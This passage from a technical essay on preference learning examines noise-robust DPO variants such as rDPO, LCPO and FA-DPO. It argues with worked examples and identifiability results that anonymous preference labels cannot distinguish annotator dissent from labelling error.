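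This result follows from the method's assumptions. Bucarelli and colleagues assume, as the Dawid-Skene model does, that each item has one true label and that annotators make errors independently. They also assume that all annotators have the same error rates and are right more than half the time. Under these assumptions, any disagreement means that at least one annotator has made an error. This is a sensible way to measure error in chest X-ray labels, but a developer studying preferences needs to find out whether disagreement is error, and the method assumes that it is.

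The estimate is also misleading when only some pairs are contested. In the earlier dataset, where 30% of pairs are contested, average agreement is about 83%, which implies an error rate of 9.6%, almost double the real slip rate of 5%. The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors would imply an error rate of 16%, although nobody knows how much of that disagreement was error. With a 16% error rate, rDPO would turn a 77% vote share into 90%.

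Bucarelli and colleagues also describe a version that gives each annotator a separate table of error rates. It could identify a careless annotator, but it would also give a consistent dissenter a high error rate, as Dawid-Skene estimation does.

Their experiments used images and short texts, not preferences between language model responses. The gains on real annotations were small. On CIFAR-10N, a set of photographs labelled by online workers, a classifier trained with their estimates was right on 74.1% of test images, against 73.9% with Dawid-Skene estimation and 73.6% with majority voting.

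### Letting the model judge the labels

A fixed flip rate treats a label that everyone would expect in the same way as a surprising one. Latent Collective Preference Optimization (LCPO), the method that Cao and colleagues propose, instead estimates the probability that each particular label is correct. Let p be the probability that the language model currently gives to the recorded choice, and η the annotator's reliability. LCPO calculates

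w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)].

It then trains the model on a soft label, with the loss −w log p − (1 − w) log(1 − p). An annotator's new reliability is the average w over that annotator's labels. To save computing time, the practical version updates η a little after each batch instead of after a full pass through the dataset.

Suppose η is 0.9 and the model gives the recorded choice a 5% chance (p = 0.05). Then w = 0.045/(0.045 + 0.095) = 0.32, so LCPO estimates that the label is probably wrong. The label's overall pull is w − p = 0.27, so training still moves the model towards it, but much less than plain DPO would (0.95). As long as η is above 0.5, w is always larger than p, and LCPO weakens the label without reversing it. Cao and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they say that the loss "flips the optimization direction" towards the true preference when w is low.

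| Model's probability for the recorded choice | w at η = 0.9 | Pull under LCPO | Pull under plain DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.99 |

Plain DPO gives extra influence to labels that contradict the model, and LCPO removes most of it. A developer would want this for misclicks, but LCPO treats a considered label for Q the same way, because w depends only on the model's prediction and the annotator's reliability.

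This creates a feedback loop. At the start of training, the model has no preference between P and Q, so labels for either reply have the same w. Because there are more labels for P, the model learns to favour P and assigns a lower probability to labels for Q. Those labels then have less influence on training, and the model moves further towards P than it would under plain DPO.

The loop converges when η is fixed. If all labels share a single reliability η, LCPO has the same best fit as rDPO with a flip rate of 1 − η. The model settles at 84% for P if η is 0.9 and at 95% if η is 0.8.

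Updating η doesn't help on this pair. When the model gives P an 84% chance, the average w is exactly 0.9, so η stays at 0.9 if it starts there, and a start of 0.8 likewise stays at 0.8. Uncontested pairs can improve the estimate. Suppose the 30% dataset has many labels per pair and the model can fit each pair separately. Starting from 0.9, η then rises to 0.95, and the fitted share for P on the contested pairs is 80%. Both figures are correct for the split world. But a start of 0.99 would also fit these data perfectly, so η would stay there. A real language model also has to generalise from pairs that often have only one label each.

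### When the method knows who gave each label

LCPO can also estimate a separate η for each annotator, which makes the feedback stronger. It then uses the same formula as Crowd-BT for the probability of a label. Suppose the model already gives the majority's choice a 95% chance on every pair in the 30% dataset, and stays fixed while η updates in full each round. A minority annotator's labels match the majority's choice on 68% of pairs, and a majority annotator's labels match it on 95%.

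| Round | η of minority annotator | w of their dissenting label | η of majority annotator | w of their slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.68 |

By the third round, LCPO assigns a majority annotator's misclick a probability of being correct more than five times that of a minority annotator's considered judgement. Both labels contradict the model equally, so the difference comes only from the annotators' records of agreeing with it. The minority annotator's η eventually settles at 0.70.

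Cao and colleagues prove that the updates converge to each annotator's true reliability from any starting point, but they assume that the model's probabilities already match the true collective preference. They define true reliability as the chance that an annotator's label matches that preference, so a careful dissenter has low reliability by definition.

They are open about this choice. They name both annotator error and "the inherent pluralism of human preferences" as reasons why labels depart from a consensus, and argue that structured disagreement is "functionally equivalent to noise" for an algorithm that looks for a single preference. This is true in the sense that a label for Q makes P harder for such an algorithm to learn, whatever the label's cause. But it doesn't follow that the annotator made a mistake, and calling η "reliability" suggests that they did.

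### Other triggers for a discount

Other robust methods use different formulas, but most of them also discount labels to which the model assigns a low probability. DPO's loss for a label is −log p, where p is that probability, so the improbable labels are the ones with high loss. A label with a 5% probability has a loss of 3.0, and one with a 95% probability has a loss of 0.05.

The simplest such method is trimming, which removes a fixed fraction of the pairs with the highest loss. Once a model has learned to prefer P, the 190 considered labels for Q and the 40 slips all have the same high loss, so trimming cannot remove the slips first. Cao and colleagues describe a related method, ROPO, which alternates between training with a noise-tolerant loss and filtering out samples that appear noisy. They also describe Hölder-DPO, whose loss removes the influence of extreme outliers without needing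 a flip rate. Dr. DPO is a "distributionally robust" version of DPO that gives high-loss pairs less weight.

*CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines two adjustments. The first starts after 30% of training. In each batch, it takes the few pairs that the model ranks most strongly against their labels and mixes the loss for the recorded choice with the loss for the opposite choice, within a budget that limits the total mixing. The second lowers the highest losses in each batch towards a threshold, but keeps some of their influence because an unusual pair may be hard and correctly labelled.

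This mixing can reverse a label, but the reversed label pulls the model only weakly. If the model gives a label a 5% chance, fully swapping the two responses replaces a pull of 0.95 toward the dissenter's choice with a pull of 0.05 away from it. Most of the dissenter's lost influence comes from removing the original pull.

The 30% delay is meant to let the model learn a useful direction first. This makes sense for random errors, because a model that has learned the general pattern can detect exceptions. On contested pairs, the general pattern is the majority's preference, so the model has time to learn that preference before the method starts checking for conflicting labels.

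*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents FA-DPO, which estimates a separate flip rate, e, for each pair of responses. The estimate uses the average and the absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, perplexities (how unlikely the text is under the model) and rewards. The loss is −log[(1 − e)p + e(1 − p)], so a pair with an estimated flip rate of 20% has the same best fit as in rDPO. At 50%, the labels on that pair have no effect, and above 50% they steer the model towards the rejected response.

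Xu and colleagues plausibly argue that long or difficult texts tire annotators and cause mistakes, but annotators also often differ in the length they prefer. If a fifth of them prefer short replies and the rest prefer long ones, the two groups will disagree mostly on pairs that differ greatly in length. FA-DPO can learn this pattern correctly and still treat the minority's preference as error, because it assumes that all annotators share one underlying preference model and that outside factors such as distraction or tampering cause any departures from it.

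Swapping the two responses doesn't change the features, so FA-DPO gives labels for P and Q the same flip rate. It can even favour the minority. If it estimated a flip rate of 80% for this pair, the best fit would be a 5% chance for P.

| Method | What triggers the discount | What happens to the label |
|---|---|---|
| LCPO | The model finds the label improbable, or its annotator has low reliability | Its pull weakens |
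| Dr. DPO | The pair has a high loss | It gets less weight |
| Hölder-DPO | The label is an extreme outlier | Its influence fades towards zero |
| ROPO | The sample appears noisy during training | It may be filtered out |
| Trimming | The loss is among the highest | It is removed |
| CompassDPO | The model strongly prefers the other response, or the loss is among the highest in the batch | Its loss is partly reversed or softened |
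| FA-DPO | The pair's length, perplexity or rewards predict a flip | Its pull weakens, or reverses above a 50% flip rate |

None of these triggers distinguishes dissent from error directly.

### Tests with artificial mistakes

Researchers often test robust losses by reversing some labels themselves, which lets them check the results against the original labels.

Chowdhury and colleagues used film reviews written by a small language model. A separate sentiment classifier supplied the true rewards, and they kept only pairs in which one review was clearly more positive. After they flipped 40% of the labels at random, rDPO achieved an average reward of 0.99, the same as plain DPO with no flips. With the flipped labels, plain DPO averaged 0.88 and cDPO 0.83.

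rDPO does so well here because it recovers the preferences from before the flips. If all the labels on a pair were correct before the flips, 60% are still correct afterwards. With unlimited labels, plain DPO fits a preference probability of 60%, cDPO with e = 0.4 fits only 52%, and rDPO returns to 100%. The experiment confirms that rDPO corrects the type of noise it was designed for. A single classifier determined every preference, so the original labels contained no dissent to preserve.

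Xu and colleagues designed a harder test, in which label flips depended on features of the pair. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences based on AI feedback, and removed pairs with similar scores to get a cleaner set. They then flipped the labels that a randomly chosen error model marked as most likely to flip. To avoid giving FA-DPO an exact copy of this error model, they gave it only the length features.

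With 40% of labels flipped, a small model trained with FA-DPO ranked 70.8% of unflipped test pairs correctly, compared with 51.9% for plain DPO and 47.7% for rDPO. The low score for rDPO suggests that a single flip rate can describe label errors poorly when they concentrate on certain pairs.

With no added flips, FA-DPO had higher accuracy than plain DPO (73.1% against 68.2%), but their win rates were almost identical (66.9% and 67.0%). FA-DPO therefore produced better replies only when the researchers had flipped some of the labels. Xu and colleagues got larger gains on a second dataset, HH Golden, but plain DPO already matched 98.9% of its test labels before they added flips, so the dataset has too little disagreement to show how a method treats dissent.

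### Tests on labels that nobody altered

Results on unaltered labels are more relevant, because those labels may include real disagreement. In the most striking of these results, LCPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score of a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters from 28.5% with plain DPO to 35.5%. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to compare replies with a set of reference replies, and these scores are corrected for the judging model's bias towards long answers. LCPO also improved results with three other training methods and with a Llama 3 model.

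This result is hard to apply to human dissent because software probably chose the winning responses in the training data. Cao and colleagues don't say who or what chose them. They used datasets from the researchers behind SimPO, another preference method, who had generated new responses to UltraFeedback's prompts. UltraFeedback's own preferences came from AI, and the name of the Llama 3 dataset includes that of ArmoRM, a reward model. The evidence for the Mistral dataset is less direct, but its responses were also newly generated, so they could not have had human labels from the original collection.

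The datasets also don't identify annotators, so Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as the work of one "virtual" annotator. They point out that two annotators with different reliabilities can be modelled as one with the average reliability. This is correct for the overall share of wrong labels, but because the experiment pooled the annotators, it did not test whether LCPO can tell a reliable annotator from an unreliable one.

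It is also unclear whether η changed during these runs. The published algorithm updates it after every batch, but according to the implementation notes, the update came after the single pass through the data. If the notes are right, the LCPO runs used a fixed flip rate of 10%. However, changing the speed of the updates affected the scores, which suggests that η did change.

The size of the gain depends on the settings. Cao and colleagues got 35.5% when they started η at 0.9, but about 31% when they started it at 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55. Other update speeds gave between 30.1% and 33.4%. All of these scores are higher than plain DPO's 28.5%, but only one setting gave the full seven-point gain.

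The researchers tested whether LCPO could estimate the reliability of two annotators, which they simulated with two copies of UltraFeedback. They randomly flipped some of the labels in one copy. LCPO's estimates closely followed the share of labels in each copy that matched GPT-4o's. This is good evidence that the method can detect an annotator who makes random errors. The experiment did not test dissent, which it could have done by giving the second copy a consistent preference for blunt replies.

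Chowdhury and colleagues' other experiment used human labels from the Anthropic dataset. With GPT-4 as the judge, rDPO improved Llama-2-7B's win rate over its starting point by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for plain DPO and 39.2% for cDPO. The labels may well include dissent, along with the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness that Siththaranjan and colleagues studied. But a single AI judge measures only how well the replies suit its own standard, so these results can't show whether rDPO had removed mistakes or had made the model worse for people who disagreed with the majority.

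Liu and colleagues also report results without added flips, using safety labels from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. One safety classifier classified 20.6% of replies to the test prompts as unsafe when a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained with plain DPO, compared with 4.5% for rDPO, 2.0% for Dr. DPO and 1.6% for CompassDPO. Robust losses are easier to justify for safety than for style, because a developer's safety policy can provide a standard for whether a label is correct.

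Even so, fewer unsafe replies do not prove that a loss identified the mislabelled pairs. On three of the four models that Liu and colleagues tested, win rates rose in the same order as the fitted gaps in the earlier table, from cDPO to plain DPO to rDPO. With Llama-3-8B, they were 59.5%, 69.2% and 82.1%. But a larger gap has the same effect as a smaller β. For P and Q, plain DPO with β at 0.041 would produce the same model as rDPO with β at 0.1. Some of the gain may therefore come from a stronger push towards the majority's choice, which would happen even if every label were an honest report.

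None of these experiments identified which labels were dissent or tested whether the trained model still served the people who gave them. Flipping labels at random can't replace such a test. If a fifth of annotators consistently wanted the opposite reply, rDPO with e = 0.2 would remove their preference just as it removes random flips, and this would count as a success in a test scored against the majority's labels.

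## When can the data not tell dissent from error?

When random flips and a minority's preference leave the same labels behind, a better loss function cannot fix the problem.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. For example, the average height of a population is identifiable from the heights of randomly chosen members. But if nobody recorded each person's sex, the average height of the men is not identifiable without further assumptions, however many people we measure. Anonymous preference data, which are preference labels stored without any record of who gave them, have a similar gap.

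### Why the two worlds produce the same anonymous data

Suppose a different, randomly chosen annotator compares the warm reply P with the blunt reply Q for each label, and the dataset stores only the label.

1. A label favours P with probability 0.77 both in the split world, where a fifth of annotators prefer Q, and in the noise world, where everyone prefers P but often slips.
2. Each label comes from a separately chosen person, so the labels are independent. In either world, any particular sequence with 770 labels for P and 230 for Q has probability 0.77^770 × 0.23^230.
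3. The same reasoning applies to every other sequence of any length, so no possible dataset is more probable in one world than in the other.

If a real split in preferences and labelling error would produce any given set of labels with equal probability, a developer who thought a split twice as likely as error before collecting any labels should still think so after collecting a million.

Many other worlds also fit. Each row of the next table gives P exactly 77% of the labels.

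| Slip rate | Annotators who prefer Q | Dissenting labels among the 230 for Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23% | 230 |
| 5% | 20% | 190 |
| 10% | 16% | 146 |
| 20% | 5% | 40 |
| 23% | 0% | 0 |

A developer who gives rDPO a flip rate is in effect choosing a row of this table.

Labelling more pairs doesn't necessarily help to tell dissent from error. In the earlier example with a third reply, M, no single Bradley-Terry model fitted the pooled vote shares. But the minority's scores were the majority's in reverse, so the shares would be the same if everyone held the majority's scores and chance flipped 20% of the labels. The poor fit shows that a single Bradley-Terry model is wrong, but not whether dissent or error is the reason.

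The argument holds only if the data is truly anonymous. A file that keeps labels in the order people gave them may reveal something about who gave each one, because neighbouring rows often come from the same person.

### Three quantities behind one vote share

Saravanan and colleagues work out exactly how much anonymous data leave open. They suppose that an annotator facing a pair may prefer P, prefer Q or have no strict preference, and they score these answers +1, −1 and 0. An annotator's lean is their average score if they could answer the same question afresh many times. Someone who picks P 95% of the time and Q 5% of the time has a lean of 0.9. Three quantities then describe a pair:

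- μ, the average preference, is the mean lean across annotators.
- τ, persistent disagreement, is the variance of the lean across annotators. It leaves out the variation in one annotator's own answers.
- α is the average probability that an annotator has no strict preference.

A forced choice hides the third answer. Saravanan and colleagues assume that annotators with no preference toss a fair coin, in which case the probability of a label for P is (1 + μ)/2. A 77% vote share therefore means that μ is 0.54. Because τ and α do not appear in the formula, the vote share does not determine them. Their theorem says that the anonymous data are compatible with every combination of α and τ that satisfies

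0 ≤ α ≤ 1 − |μ| and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²,

and with no others.

The limits on α and τ both come from a constraint on each annotator's lean. For example, an annotator who has no preference 40% of the time cannot have a lean above 0.6 or below −0.6. Averaging this constraint over annotators gives the limit on α. Because the square of a lean between −1 and 1 is no larger than its absolute value, the average squared lean is at most 1 − α. Subtracting μ² gives the limit on τ.

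Saravanan and colleagues construct populations to show that every permitted combination can occur. If all annotators have the same lean, τ is zero. If each annotator always prefers P, always prefers Q or never has a preference, τ reaches its upper limit. Mixtures of these two populations produce every value of τ in between.

For P and Q, if everyone has a strict preference (α = 0), τ can be anywhere from 0 to 0.71. In the split world, the leans are 0.9 and −0.9, so τ is 0.81 − 0.54², or about 0.52. In the noise world, everyone has a lean of 0.54, so τ is 0.

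In another possible case, 54% of annotators always prefer P and 46% have no preference. The undecided annotators choose at random, which adds 23% of all labels to each reply, so P again gets 77%.

| World | α | τ | What the 230 labels for Q are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 0 | 0.52 | 190 considered choices and 40 slips |
| Noise | 0 | 0 | 230 slips |
| Undecided | 0.46 | 0.25 | 230 coin tosses |

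In the undecided world, nobody prefers Q and nobody has made a mistake, so treating the labels for Q as dissent would be as wrong as treating them as error.

The uncertainty about τ is greatest when the vote is close. On an evenly split pair, τ can be anywhere from 0 to 1, but on a pair with a 95% majority it can only be between 0 and 0.19. Anonymous data are therefore least informative about the cause of disagreement on the pairs where annotators disagree most.

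Saravanan and colleagues assumed that annotators with no preference choose by fair coin because this is the most favourable case for forced-choice data. Suppose instead that 40% of annotators have no preference, and three quarters of them click P because it is longer. Their clicks give P 30% of all labels, so only 47% of annotators need to prefer P for its total to reach 77%. The remaining 13% prefer Q. The true μ is then 0.34, but a developer who assumed fair coins would estimate it as 0.54.

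Even if a developer knew that τ was zero, the labels for Q might not be slips. Every annotator might be torn between the two replies and, after careful thought, choose Q 23% of the time. Annotators would withdraw their labels for Q only in the noise world, but τ is zero in both cases.

### Why no test can separate matched worlds

Saravanan and colleagues prove that no statistical test can distinguish the split world from the noise world using only the anonymous labels. Suppose a test returns "noise world" with probability c when the noise world is real. The labels have the same distribution in the split world, so the test returns "noise world" with probability c there too. Its error rate is therefore 1 − c in the noise world and c in the split world. These rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more, while a coin toss has an error rate of 50% in both worlds.

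The same argument applies to decisions. If the developer ought to clean up the labels in one world and serve the two groups separately in the other, any rule based on anonymous labels picks the wrong action at least half the time in one of them. Collecting more labels doesn't reduce this error. In a simulation with 512 anonymous labels per pair, Saravanan and colleagues had a rule choose between cleaning up labels, personalising the model and asking annotators for more information. With only those labels to go on, the rule did little better than chance. (They generated the data from the constructions in their proof, so the simulation illustrates the theorem without showing how often real datasets pose the problem.)

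Developers can still use evidence from outside the labels to estimate how many annotators dissent. For example, a developer who measured a 5% slip rate on questions with checkable answers could apply it to P and Q and conclude that 20% of annotators prefer Q. This would be a reasonable estimate, but it assumes that annotators are as careful about tone as about facts and that none are undecided. The developer cannot confirm either assumption from the anonymous labels.

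Anonymous comparisons are still good evidence about vote shares. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* examines what information about preferences a set of comparisons contains, without assuming hidden quality scores. As Saravanan and colleagues describe the result, comparisons determine how often people prefer each response to each of the others. A developer who only needs to know which response most people choose can use such data.

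### How much the minority cares is hidden too

Even if a developer accepts every label as honest, anonymous data are not enough to identify the response with the highest average reward across annotators. In each row of the next table, 80% of annotators belong to the majority, and P wins 77% of comparisons. A positive reward gap favours P.

| Population | Majority's gap | Minority's gap | Average gap | Variance of the gap |
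|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alike | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Split world | 2.94 | −2.94 | 1.77 | 5.5 |
| Intense minority | 3.25 | −20 | −1.40 | 86 |

P has the higher average reward in the first two populations and Q in the third, but their anonymous labels are identical.

Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If there are at least two responses and two types of annotator, no algorithm that uses anonymous labels can rank the responses by average reward reliably better than guessing for every possible population. One of their proofs takes any population, adds many people who are indifferent to everything, and scales up everyone else's rewards to keep the averages the same. For example, if 99% of the new population is indifferent, the other 1% have rewards 100 times as large as before.

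Nearly all the labels are now coin tosses, and as the factor grows, the data become indistinguishable from pure coin tosses, whichever response originally had the highest average reward. An algorithm that worked for every population would therefore have to produce different rankings from the same coin tosses.

The proof relies on a few people with enormous rewards, so it is less alarming in practice than it sounds. In the 80:20 table above, Q overtakes P only when the minority's gap is below about −13. A developer with good reason to rule out such strong feelings in a population split this way could still conclude that P has the higher average. Shirali and colleagues also say that extra assumptions might make it possible to identify types of annotator from anonymous data, but the developer would need evidence for those assumptions from outside the labels.

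A second result concerns the last column of the table, the variance of the reward gap across users. Shirali and colleagues needed this variance to correct DPO for disagreement, but they prove that no M-estimator can consistently estimate it from anonymous data. An M-estimator minimises a sum of losses, one per label, so the class includes maximum likelihood and most practical training methods. Without annotator information, the expected loss depends on the mixture of users only through the overall vote share. The three populations in the table have the same vote share, so an M-estimator gives the same variance estimate for all three.

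### Opposed groups that cancel out

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that data may not reveal hidden groups of annotators even when it contains many kinds of response, as real datasets do. In the paper's model, each annotator has a set of weights on features such as relevance and style, and a response's reward is the weighted sum of its features. Each annotator makes a single comparison.

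If half the annotators have one set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights, every pair of responses splits 50:50, because a response that someone in the first half would pick 90% of the time is one that someone in the second half would pick 10% of the time. The data look the same whether one group wants warmth and the other bluntness, one wants jokes and the other solemnity, or everyone is indifferent.

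Asking each person to pick the best of three responses can distinguish divided annotators from indifferent ones when pairwise comparisons can't. Suppose half the annotators score responses P, M and Q at 4, 2 and 0, and the other half score them at 0, 2 and 4. All three pairwise comparisons split evenly, as they would if everyone were indifferent. In a three-way choice, the extended Bradley-Terry formula makes an annotator's probability of picking a response proportional to e^score. P and Q then get 44% of the choices each and M gets 12%, whereas indifferent annotators would give each response 33%.

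Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that such choices can identify the whole distribution of weights, even with one choice per person. The theorem requires that features vary enough, that people's weights are independent of which responses they see, and that everyone chooses according to the formula. The last condition is crucial for telling dissent from error, because the same 44:12:44 split would appear if everyone preferred P but half the annotators thought they had to pick the worst response. Three-way choices can therefore reveal two opposite patterns without showing that both reflect what annotators actually prefer.

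Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users with three personality types, two of which were exact opposites. Each user made one choice. The researchers then applied EM-DPO, which infers hidden groups and trains a model for each. When users chose between two phrases, the best models for the two opposed types ranked 52% and 55% of test pairs correctly, barely above chance. Three-way choices raised both figures to 58%. When the researchers supplied the true types and plenty of data, accuracy was 76% and 77%, so the groups were not easy to learn in practice even though they were identifiable in theory.

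Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, proving that two-way comparisons cannot reveal correlations between preferences, while best-of-three choices can. Their result is for a correlated probit model, a relative of Bradley-Terry in which a person's liking for one option may go with a liking for another. MIT News' *When it comes to predicting people’s preferences* gives the example of a fan of independent films, who may also like foreign films but have less interest in Hollywood action films.

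Correlations between labels can also help tell dissent from error. If the people who want a blunt reply to one prompt also want one to the next, their labels form a pattern that independent errors would not produce. To find this pattern in two-way comparisons, a developer needs to know which labels came from the same person.

### What do annotator identities add?

Dumoulin and colleagues suggest giving each annotator an ID and predicting each one's preferences separately. To see how this could help, suppose each annotator judges ten different pairs like P and Q, each with a warm reply and a blunt one. In the split world, about 20% of annotators pick the warm reply no more than twice, because the same people want bluntness every time, compared with only about 0.02% in the noise world. The vote share is 77% in both worlds, but grouping the labels by annotator would make the difference obvious.

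This works only if the ten pairs are alike, which is a judgement about the text of the responses. Showing the same person the same pair again would avoid that assumption. Saravanan and colleagues prove that such repeats identify τ and that letting people abstain identifies α.

The developer can also compare annotators with each other. In the dataset with 30% contested pairs, a minority annotator matches the majority's view 68% of the time. The next table shows how often two annotators agree, and how often they would if each departed from the majority's view independently.

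| Two annotators | Actual agreement | Agreement predicted by independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both in the majority | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| One from each group | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| Both in the minority | 90.5% | 56.5% |

Two minority annotators who hold the same view on every pair, and who each slip independently 5% of the time, agree when both slip or neither does, which is on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of pairs. If they were just unreliable, each independently right 68% of the time, they would agree on only 0.68² + 0.32² = 56.5%. Shared dissent therefore produces more agreement between dissenters than independent error would, and some annotator models use this difference to detect it.

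Two annotators who judged the same 20 pairs of responses would agree on about 18 if they shared a view and on about 11 if their errors were independent. That gap is noticeable, but a developer who checks thousands of pairs of annotators will find some who agree on 18 by chance. A bigger problem is that in many datasets, annotators don't judge the same responses. OpenAI gave most InstructGPT comparisons to only one contractor, so even if the data identified who made each judgement, few pairs of contractors would have judged the same responses.

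Without overlap, the developer has to learn each person's preferences from different pairs. Chidambaram and colleagues show that enough varied comparisons from one person can identify that person's weights. But the number of comparisons needed grows with the number of features in the reward model, which they expect to be very high in realistic models. Shirali and colleagues show that a coarser measure, the variance of the reward gap, can be estimated approximately from just two labels per person, provided that many people give two.

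High agreement within a minority rules out independent slips, but the annotators may share a mistake rather than values. Two annotators who always click the longer reply will agree on every pair without reading the replies. Two who share a false belief about antibiotics will make the same mistakes on medical questions.

### A dissenter with no allies

Agreement rates cannot distinguish dissent from error if only one person in the pool holds the minority view. Suppose this annotator sincerely disagrees with the majority on the 30% of pairs that are contested, and slips at random on 5% of all pairs. A second annotator shares the majority's values but slips at random on 32% of pairs. If everyone else slips on 5%, both annotators agree with each remaining annotator 66.2% of the time.

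The votes cannot distinguish a careful lone dissenter from a careless annotator, because every possible set of votes is as likely with one as with the other. The majority annotators slip equally often on contested and uncontested pairs, so their labels don't show which pairs are contested. The dissenter's departures from the majority therefore look as randomly scattered as the careless annotator's.

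The text of the responses may still help distinguish dissent from error. If one annotator's unusual choices nearly all favour the blunter reply, random carelessness is unlikely to explain them. However, blunter replies tend to be shorter, so someone who clicks the shorter reply without reading would produce much the same pattern.

Lone dissenters are probably common in small annotator pools. OpenAI hired about 40 people for InstructGPT. If 2% of a population held some view, a random sample of 40 would include nobody who held it 45% of the time, exactly one such person 36% of the time, and two or more only 19% of the time.

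### When a misunderstanding is as stable as a principle

Even with unlimited labels, a record of who gave each one, and many repeated answers from every annotator on every pair, the developer could not tell the split world from a misreading world. In the misreading world, everyone wants a sympathetic reply, but a fifth of annotators think they are being asked which reply gets to the point faster. Those annotators pick Q 95% of the time and pick the other reply by mistake the rest of the time.

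The misreaders make the same choices as the split world's dissenters, agree with each other just as often, and are just as consistent when asked again. τ is 0.52 in both worlds. Saravanan and colleagues likewise say of their own measure that persistent disagreement may come from lasting differences in values, but also from different rubrics or hidden interpretations of the task.

An annotator's choices across different kinds of pairs can rule out some misunderstandings. Someone who had reversed the scale would prefer false answers to true ones, but the minority annotators in the 30% dataset agree with everyone else on uncontested pairs. Someone who thought the question was always about speed would pick the shorter recipe as well as the shorter reply to a panicking speaker, while someone who just dislikes effusive sympathy might prefer the longer recipe.

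But there is always another misunderstanding that fits the choices, such as thinking that speed matters only when the person asking is upset. Many of these are far-fetched, and a developer can reasonably ignore them, but others are ordinary, such as taking "helpful" to mean "actionable" when the guideline is vague.

More labels cannot settle these cases because a label records only what someone chose, not whether they would withdraw it on checking.

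| Data held | What a developer can tell | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous two-way choices | The vote share on each pair | Whether minority labels are slips, dissent or forced guesses, and how strongly people feel |
| Anonymous best-of-three choices | Whether there are opposed groups, if everyone follows the assumed formula | Whether each group is choosing sincerely |
| Names, but no pairs in common | Each person's habits across similar pairs, if the pairs really are alike | Whether a habit comes from a preference or a shortcut |
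| Names and pairs in common | Whether several people share the same departures from the majority | Whether a lone dissenter is just careless, and whether a group shares a value or a mistake |
| Unlimited labels from known people, including repeats | Every stable pattern of choice | Whether a stable pattern comes from a principle or a misunderstanding |

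## How much disagreement in real preference data is error?

A developer can't tell from anonymous labels how many are errors, so one who needs a flip rate has to find it elsewhere. Researchers often say that 20–40% of preference pairs are noisy. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) makes this claim, but its figure for human annotators measures how often two people disagreed, not how often either was wrong.

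### Where the 20–40% figure comes from

Gao and colleagues call a preference noisy if it disagrees with the ground truth, such as the preferences of domain experts. Their table of noise rates has only one row for human annotators, which gives 19–37% on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions for testing chatbots. They describe this range as the share of crowd workers' preferences that are noisy, and cite *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng and colleagues, 2023).

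Zheng and colleagues asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare answers from six language models. The researchers considered them more skilled than average crowd workers. On the first turn of each conversation, two people agreed 81% of the time if ties are excluded and 63% if they are included. Subtracting these figures from 100% gives disagreement rates of 19% and 37%. The higher rate includes, as noise, cases where one person called a tie and another picked a winner.

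Even if every disagreement came from independent errors, a disagreement rate of 19% would imply an error rate of only about 11%. The actual error rate could be higher, though, because two people who make the same mistake agree.

The other rows of the table compare AI judges and reward models with human labels, with noise rates from 15% to about 41%. Those rows use human labels as the ground truth, although the first row counts up to 37% of them as noise. By this measure, GPT-4 has a lower noise rate on MT-Bench (15% without ties) than the people it is compared with (19%).

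When someone's choice differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed that person GPT-4's judgement. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. People and GPT-4 differed on about a third of first-turn votes, counting ties, which suggests that people might withdraw roughly 12% of all labels on checking. This estimate is crude because some people may have deferred to a confident explanation, and the check missed any mistakes that people and GPT-4 both made.

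The experiments by Gao and colleagues also support the earlier warning that ten more percentage points of noise can lower win rate by 30 points. Win rate fell that steeply only when more than 40% of labels were already wrong. Below 30% noise, ten extra points lowered it by less than ten points. In these experiments, the correct preferences came from a reward model with 11 billion parameters, so every label that differed from them was an error by construction.

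Some later work describes the 20–40% figure more strongly. *PORT* (2026) says that 20–40% of annotations in commonly used datasets "contain labeling errors", and cites the paper on ROPO. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instead recommends flip rates of 5–20% as covering most real annotation noise. The choice of rate greatly affects rDPO. On the pair P and Q, a flip rate of 5% leaves Q with a 20% share, a rate of 20% cuts that share to 5%, and any rate of 23% or more, which includes most of the 20–40% range, makes the best-fitting gap infinite.

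### What do annotators disagree about?

Another approach is to read the disputed pairs and look for reasons why annotators disagreed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for two datasets in *Diverging Preferences*. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four annotators, who could call a tie or say that one response was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each response on its own, from 1 to 5. NVIDIA's public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, but the researchers had all the individual scores.

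A pair of responses can be called diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who thought it significantly better.

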